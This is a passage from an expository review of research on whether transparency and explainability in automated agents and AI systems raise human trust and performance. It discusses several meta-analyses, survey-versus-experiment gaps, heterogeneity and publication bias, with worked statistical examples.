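| Usability | 3 | Conflicting |
| Trust | 3 | Rose in two, with different information; no overall difference in the third |

The decision time results would be less reassuring today, because people in the 2020 replication of the vehicle planner experiment took longer with more transparent displays. One odd usability result is that people rated RoboLeader's interface as less usable when it gave only its reasons, although that display led them to accept the fewest wrong recommendations.

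Bhaskara also noted that none of the five studies tested whether operators had acquired an accurate picture of how the agent operates. Researchers expect transparency to provide this picture, which should then calibrate operators' trust and improve their decisions.

A larger review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, published in 2024, covers 17 experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents, or only monitored them. They concluded that transparency shows promise for situation awareness and performance, without adding to workload, when people respond to proposals or supervise, but they did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitor. Results also varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. They did not set out to review trust as an outcome.

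The review is part of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which also reports a later experiment on ships that avoid collisions by themselves. Transparency affected the 34 participating navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. These results match the review's, and they are useful evidence because the participants were professionals rather than students.

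These reviews describe results in words, which makes it hard to say how large a benefit is. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled the experimental results statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Researchers cite this work and a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft as evidence that people can use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

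Rajabiyazdi was more cautious in a University of Toronto thesis from the same year. One of its meta-analyses combined ten studies, and Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from it that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

That is a weaker statement than saying that transparency does not help. Suppose ten experiments each measure an effect with a standard error of 0.3 standard deviations. If transparency has the same effect everywhere, the average of the ten has a standard error of

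0.3 ÷ √10, or about 0.09.

If the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error becomes

√((0.3² + 0.5²) ÷ 10), or about 0.18.

The average then has to be about twice as large to rule out zero. The effect probably does vary between tasks, as the vehicle planner and RoboLeader experiments suggest.

Tatasciore and colleagues avoided much of this variation by pooling only their own group's experiments, which all used the same vehicle task. Besides the gains in accuracy and trust, people with more transparent displays decided faster and reported less workload. This is the clearest pooled result in favour of transparency because it covers all four outcomes, but it may not hold for other tasks.

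The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it appears. There were only a few experiments to review, so the later reviews almost certainly include some of those that Bhaskara described in 2017. Treating each review as separate evidence would count the same students several times.

### Explainability and trust

There is much more research on explaining AI models. For *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024 and kept 90 of the 1,305 studies they found. They use "trust" to mean confidence in a system and its predictability, which is closer to a judgement of trustworthiness than to willingness to be vulnerable.

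The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (The text of the article gives 0.194, which makes no practical difference.) Squaring it gives the shared variance:

0.196² = 0.038, or about 3.8 per cent.

More than 96 per cent of the variation in trust therefore had no linear connection with explainability. If we split people at the midpoint of each measure, a correlation of this size would put about 56 of every 100 people with the more explainable systems in the more trusting half, compared with 50 if there were no connection. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results. It is weak on the scale they use, which defines moderate correlations as those between 0.3 and 0.5.

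Results also varied between the studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78 per cent, which means that about 78 per cent of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate that the true correlation has a variance of 0.009 across settings (a standard deviation of about 0.095), which implies that it would fall between roughly 0.01 and 0.38 in most of them. Explanations may therefore have almost no effect on trust in some systems and a moderate effect in others.

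A small average correlation could even be a good sign. If explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, the two effects would partly cancel out in the average, even though the explanations had done what they should. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who similarly argue that models people can understand may also lead to distrust, because they let users work out whether to trust them. To check this, a meta-analysis would have to separate studies of accurate and inaccurate systems, but Atf and Lewis report a single figure for both.

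They also describe a study that suggests what some of the other 96 per cent might be. Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a new district of Vienna on a digital tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of how the tool calculated the figures, but the explanations did not noticeably change their experience or their intention to use it. Their trust came largely from the belief that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made the tool. In the 1995 model's terms, they seem to have judged the makers' benevolence.

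### Why surveys and experiments differ

Surveys seem to support the link between transparency and trust much more often than experiments do. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used a language model to extract 308,802 findings, which they call claims, from 31,741 open-access papers. Among claims that one thing affects another, the effect of transparency on trust was the most common, with 121 claims from 116 papers. They sorted most of these claims by type of study:

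| Type of study | Trust rises | Trust falls | No effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation without controls, such as a survey | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

Trust rose in 91 per cent of the observational claims and 57 per cent of the experimental ones. If the claims were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

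But these are counts of claims, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the counts do not estimate a pooled effect or explain the gap. A survey of 5,000 people counts as much as an experiment with 15, and a tiny increase in trust counts as much as a huge one. "No effect" usually means that researchers found no significant difference, which is common in small studies even when the effect is real.

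Sample size alone could produce most of the gap between surveys and experiments. Suppose the true effect everywhere were the correlation of 0.196 from Atf and Lewis, which is equivalent to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups. A survey of 300 people would then find a significant increase in trust about 93 per cent of the time, and an experiment with two groups of 50 about half the time. These sample sizes are invented, but they give nearly the same percentages as the Atlas without any difference in what surveys and experiments measure. However, sample size cannot explain the seven surveys in which trust fell.

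Surveys probably also exaggerate the link between transparency and trust. In a typical survey, the same person rates how transparent a system is and how much they trust it, so a general liking for the system can raise both ratings. Someone who already trusts the system may also assume that it is transparent. Experiments that randomly assign which display each person sees largely remove both problems.

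"Transparency" also tends to refer to different things in surveys and experiments. Survey respondents rate how transparent a system seems, while experimenters change what it displays. A person may not notice the change, as when the students watching the robotic mule largely ignored its predictions. Perceived transparency could therefore be strongly linked to trust even if adding information to a screen had little effect. An experiment could test this by varying the display at random and also asking people how transparent the system seemed.

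The experimental row probably leaves out many relevant experiments. The Atlas stores comparisons separately from effects, so this table may omit a finding that people trusted one display more than another. Controlled experiments supplied only 12 per cent of the claims about transparency and trust, but 44 per cent of the claims about people's judgements of technology in general. Fourteen claims are too few to represent research on transparency, and the missing claims could raise or lower the percentage.

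Summarising a study as a single arrow from transparency to trust can also leave out important findings. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with an AI's help under four levels of transparency. Their trust did not change significantly, but they used more of the AI's suggestions on a harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate. The Atlas counts this as "no effect", although the result about reliance is more worrying. In a study by Ngo, people's intention to use a system was highest at a moderate level of transparency, which a count of increases and decreases cannot represent.

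### Missing results

Publication bias affects every pooled figure in this field. It arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish results that show an effect. With two groups of 25 people, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If transparency raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations and only significant increases were published, every published experiment of this size would show an increase of at least 0.57, nearly three times the true effect, and so would the average of a hundred such experiments.

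Colquitt and colleagues tried to reduce publication bias by looking for conference papers and unpublished manuscripts. Atf and Lewis relied on a funnel plot, a graph that sets each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies vary more by chance, but they should spread evenly on both sides of the average. If studies with disappointing results are missing, one side looks empty. Atf and Lewis saw a symmetrical plot and concluded there was little bias.

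A funnel plot judged by eye is a fairly weak check, especially when the studies differ as much as these did. It also cannot reveal a fault that all the studies share. If every survey inflated the correlation by the same amount because people rated explainability and trust together, the plot would shift sideways but stay symmetrical.

Reviews can also miss some kinds of published results more often than others. Atf and Lewis had to exclude studies that did not report the statistics they needed, such as sample sizes and correlations. These exclusions could remove more null results than positive ones, because researchers who find no effect may write only that trust did not differ and leave out the numbers. The Atlas could also lose null results if a paper mentions them only in passing and the language model overlooks them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend that experts check the extracted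 claims and that later versions cover more than open-access papers.

Journals may prefer a surprising finding, such as that explanations backfire, to another modest benefit, so publication bias does not always favour results that show higher trust. Preregistration reduces the bias in both directions because readers can see which outcomes the researchers planned to measure and ask about any that are missing.
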